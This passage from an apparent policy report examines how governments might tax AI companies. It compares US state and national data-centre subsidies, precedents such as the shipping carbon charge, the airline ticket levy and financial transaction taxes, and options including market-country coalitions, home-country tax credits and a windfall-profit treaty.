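| Tax on chips, electricity or computing | No, but other host countries can undercut it |
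| Withholding tax on payments to a foreign company | Yes, if a tax treaty forbids it |
| Formula that divides a company's profit | Yes, because it has to give up tax |
| Higher minimum tax on profits | Yes in practice, for American companies |
| Tax on excess profits, or a tax paid in shares | Yes, because it is usually the country that can impose it |

Country M could remove the treaty obstacle by ending its tax treaty with the home country, which most such treaties allow after notice. It could then tax payments to the example company under its own law. But its businesses would lose the treaty's protection when they invested in the home country, and foreign investors in Country M might face higher taxes too.

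### How US states compete for data centres

Forty American states subsidise data centres, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank. Most of them exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax. The exemption is worth a lot because AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years. A $5 billion data centre could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment, according to a Tax Foundation estimate cited in Hong's *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (2026). On $1 billion of equipment a year, an exemption from a 6% sales tax would save $60 million.

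States badly underestimated the cost of their tax exemptions. AJC's *DATA SURGE* (2026) reported that Georgia raised its estimate of the tax it would waive in fiscal year 2026 from $327 million to $2.5 billion. According to Bloomberg Government, Texas originally predicted a cost of $130 million a year, and Virginia's exemption costs about 16 times early projections. At least 14 states do not publish the cost.

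| State | Revenue given up | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 | Kept the exemption but approved a tax on data centres' electricity |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion in 2025 | Governor paused the exemption for new applicants |
| Texas | $1 billion in fiscal 2025, $1.3 billion expected in 2026 | — |
| Georgia | $474 million in fiscal 2025, $2.5 billion expected in 2026 | — |
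| Arizona | — | Froze the exemption through 2029 |
| Maine | — | Repealed all its data-centre subsidies |

The Ohio figure and the Texas forecast come from a report by the campaign group Good Jobs First, which AutoInformed summarised. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes Virginia's electricity tax as the first statewide tax of its kind. *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) reports the Arizona freeze.

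US states have begun to cut back their data center subsidies, but most of the subsidies remain. Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to limit them in 2026, and eight states passed one. Only Maine ended its subsidies completely. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused theirs. Washington State's governor wants to abolish the state's last exemption, which would raise more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

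Whether the exemptions attract much investment is disputed. The Georgia study estimated that 70% of the state's data centres would exist without the exemption. On that estimate, charging the tax in 2025 would have raised about $332 million from those data centres and lost the state about $42 million in other revenue from the rest. But an executive at the property firm JLL, which earns money from data-centre projects and so has an interest in the subsidies, told Fortune (2025) that a state without an exemption is "often a nonstarter" for the largest operators. Both claims could be true, because the largest operators can choose among many states and may be the most sensitive to tax. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that repeals could raise costs by 7% or more, which is easily enough to determine the choice between two similar sites.

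A host also loses less than it might expect when a data centre goes elsewhere. Hong describes a Georgia Tech study in which local employment rose by about 3.5% and wages by 5% after a data centre opened, but electricity prices also rose by about 5%. Brookings found no effect on wages and fewer jobs than the industry had promised. Georgia lost about $43,000 in revenue for each job its tax exemption created, and more than four-fifths of those jobs were in construction.

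### Competition between countries

Data centres accounted for more than a fifth of the value of new foreign investment projects worldwide in 2025, according to UN figures in PIB's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an Indian government briefing. National governments compete for data centres much as American states do. Ramzanali cites an estimate that the US federal government also gave Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia $75 billion in tax breaks in 2025, though these were not only for AI.

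In September 2026 Brazil created Redata, a scheme that suspends federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, companies must use renewable or low-emission power and normally reserve at least 10% of the new capacity for Brazilian customers, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*. Startupi's *Redata* (2026) put the cost for 2026 at R$5.2 billion (roughly $1 billion). The real cost will probably be much lower. On 24 November no data centre could use the scheme yet, and its most valuable benefits were due to expire on 31 December, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026).

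India's 2026–27 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve the world from Indian data centres. Sales to Indian customers would have to go through an Indian reseller, whose profit India would still tax. The Indian company that runs the data centre would also pay tax. If that company belonged to the foreign group and had costs of $100 million a year, it could report a profit of $15 million without a detailed check of its transfer prices.

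India's plan reflects the difference between taxing computers and taxing customers. A company that buys $10 billion of servers can avoid a 10% chip tax of $1 billion by installing them in another country and serving the same customers from there. A tax on computing can therefore fail even if most countries adopt it, provided the others have enough land and electricity. A low rate might survive, as Virginia seems to believe, because operators value the state's existing network of data centres.

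Moving its servers would not help the example company avoid a 3% tax on its sales in Country M. It would still owe $60 million on $2 billion of revenue, and could avoid the tax only by giving up that revenue. A tax on sales can therefore start with one country, while a tax on computing needs nearly every suitable host country to join.

Some customers could also avoid a sales tax. A multinational could buy AI through an office in a country without the tax, and some customers could switch to open-weight models. They would have little reason to do either at a rate of 3%, but more at 20%.

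### Levies on ships, flights and share trades

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has planned a charge on ship emissions that is the closest any industry has come to a worldwide tax. The draft that governments approved in April 2025, by 63 votes to 16, sets two limits on the emissions from a ship's fuel. A ship would pay $100 for each tonne of greenhouse gas between the stricter limit and the looser one, and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries and others clean up their shipping.

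The United States then threatened supporters of the charge with sanctions and visa restrictions. In October 2025, governments voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. In September 2026, the plan survived another American attempt to weaken it, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026).

The IMO's carbon price on shipping stalled again in December. Most countries still supported it, including China, Brazil and the EU, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). But the IMO did not hold the special session at which they could have adopted it. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to put into practice (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry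 seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Governments will instead discuss a weaker text in April 2027. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that no charge can begin before 2029 and that ships would not have to comply until 2030.

Two-thirds of the voting members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) can adopt the shipping charge, which then takes effect unless enough members object, so the US Senate would not have to ratify it. Members can also enforce IMO rules in their own ports against ships from any country. American pressure worked despite these legal strengths because it came before adoption and targeted the governments that had to vote.

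The airline-ticket levy avoided such a vote. In July 2006 France began charging departing passengers from €1 for an economy seat within Europe to €40 for a business-class seat on a long flight. Chile, South Korea and several African countries introduced similar charges. Much of the money went to Unitaid, an agency that helps poor countries get treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Each country collected the levy under its own law from airlines of every nationality. An airline could avoid it only by giving up flights from that country.

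The levy also stayed small. France raised roughly €200 million a year for most of its history, and most countries never joined. Britain and Brazil helped found Unitaid but paid their share from their ordinary budgets. Because the charge was only a few euros on a plane ticket, nobody had much reason to retaliate.

In 2011 the European Commission proposed an EU financial transaction tax of 0.1% on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives, which it expected to raise €57 billion a year. Britain and Sweden were among the opponents, so eleven countries decided to go ahead without the rest. They argued about which trades to tax and how to divide the revenue. Estonia dropped out, and the others have never introduced a common tax.

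Sweden had reason to be wary because it had taxed trades that went through Swedish brokers in the 1980s, and by 1990 more than half the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. Britain's tax on share purchases has lasted because it applies to shares in British companies wherever the buyer lives. France, Italy and Spain later introduced similar national taxes.

The levies that lasted apply to something that cannot easily move, such as a departing passenger or a British company's shares, and each government could introduce one without the others. A tax on AI sales has the same legal advantages, but politically it looks more like the shipping charge because it would cost powerful American companies a lot of money.

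### A coalition of market countries

Market countries could agree to introduce the same tax on AI sales on the same day and to respond together if the United States imposed tariffs on any of them. Each country could collect the tax alone, but cooperating would help protect them from tariffs. Ten countries like Country M would between them provide half of the example company's revenue and export $100 billion of goods to the United States, so a tariff on all of them would hurt American buyers much more than a tariff on one.

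The United States could break up such a coalition by offering a deal to whichever member left first. If Country M's exporters already faced a tariff and bore a tenth of it, a cut of six percentage points would be worth $60 million a year to them, as much as the whole tax. Supporters of the shipping charge had a majority in April 2025 but lost the October vote after the American threats. A coalition that included the EU would be harder to split because the EU can retaliate as a bloc, but EU members have not agreed even on an advertising tax.

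### A home-country tax with credits

Conflict with the United States would disappear if it taxed its own AI companies. Suppose it charged 3% on their worldwide sales, and other countries agreed to credit that tax against any similar tax of their own. The example company would pay $1.2 billion and would not be taxed twice on the same sales. But Country M would collect nothing instead of $60 million, so it would gain only if the United States chose to share the revenue.

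Country M would do better if the credit ran the other way, with the United States subtracting foreign AI taxes from its own. Country M could then collect $60 million without raising the company's total bill, and every other market country would have a reason to introduce the same tax. Congress used this method on American states in the 1920s, when Florida was attracting rich residents by promising not to tax inheritances. A 1926 law let state inheritance taxes offset up to 80% of the federal estate tax. A state without such a tax then saved its residents little, and nearly every state adopted one.

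This plan's weakness is that Congress would have to tax a leading American industry and then let other governments keep up to $720 million of the $1.2 billion. Congress accepted a similar loss in 1926, but that money went to American states, and Casar's and Sanders's bills would also spend the proceeds on Americans.

### Chips and customers as leverage

The United States controls exports of most of the chips used to train leading models, and it could make access to them conditional on joining a tax agreement. It has already used this control to raise money for itself. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. But although the United States has the most power over chips, it would also lose the most from sharing tax. The Netherlands and Taiwan also control essential steps in chip-making, but both depend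 on the United States for their security.

Market countries could instead threaten to cut off access to their customers. If Country M barred the example company until it paid the tax, the company would lose $400 million of profit to avoid a $60 million tax, so it would probably pay. But while the ban lasted, Country M's businesses would lose tools that their foreign competitors still had. The threat is most believable from a very large market, or from a country whose businesses could easily switch to another supplier's models.

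### A treaty for very large profits

Governments could sign a treaty now that takes effect only once AI companies' combined profits reach a set level, such as 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion a year. This would cost home countries nothing today. Uncertainty about AI also makes such a treaty easier to accept, since countries that expect modest profits would think they were giving up very little.

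AI developers might accept a windfall clause because none of them knows which will win. The United States has less reason to join a global tax because it already knows that its companies are ahead. If American AI companies made $1.2 trillion in profit on sales of $3 trillion, with 60% of those sales abroad, Pillar One's formula would cost the US Treasury about $28 billion a year. The United States could withdraw as profits approached the level that would trigger the tax, as most treaties allow. Negotiators could require several years' notice, but that would make the United States less willing to sign. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as an AI profit.

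### Who would collect and spend the money

An international body that taxed AI companies would need to see their accounts, send them bills and make them pay. A few bodies have had some of these powers. From 1952 the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged producers a levy that was normally limited to 1% of the value of their output. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds still bill large oil importers in more than 100 countries and use the money to compensate victims of tanker spills. Both relied on national authorities to make companies pay, and both spent the money for purposes tied to the industry that paid it. Supporters of a global AI tax disagree about whether to spend the revenue on displaced workers, basic incomes, poor countries or access to AI.

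States resist giving a global body the power to tax partly because they would lose influence over it. The UN depends on contributions from its members, who can withhold money when they object to what it does. In 1999 the US Congress agreed to pay much of the country's debt to the UN only if the UN met certain conditions, including not taxing Americans. Voters also could not remove a UN agency that taxed them too heavily, as they can a government.

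How to divide votes over spending is just as contentious. If a global body collected 3% of the example company's sales, $480 million of the tax would come from sales to Americans. Under the UN's usual rule, the United States would have one vote out of 193 on how to spend it. Using the International Monetary Fund's system, which gives richer countries more votes, would be more acceptable to the United States but leave poor countries with little influence over a fund meant to help them.

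The shipping talks have run into the same resistance. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed letting companies invest in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the IMO's fund, and the new text includes this as an option. Companies could earn a return on the investments. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would probably go to profitable projects and that small island states would "be the last to benefit".

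Even the UN tax convention would leave collection to governments. Its draft provides for a secretariat and regular meetings of members, but no international tax office. Campaigners see the convention as a way to pay for global goals. *COP31 failed in Antalya. Nairobi is where we can start fixing it* (Chaparro-Hernandez, 2026) compares the $583 billion that the Tax Justice Network estimates countries lose each year to cross-border tax abuse with the $300 billion a year that rich countries have promised to help raise for climate action. But any money recovered would go to national treasuries, and governments would decide whether to spend it on climate action.

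The airline levy's method is the easiest for states to accept, because each government collects the tax and passes some of it on. It also lets a government keep more of the money when its budget is short. France sharply increased its ticket levy in March 2025, mainly to reduce its deficit.
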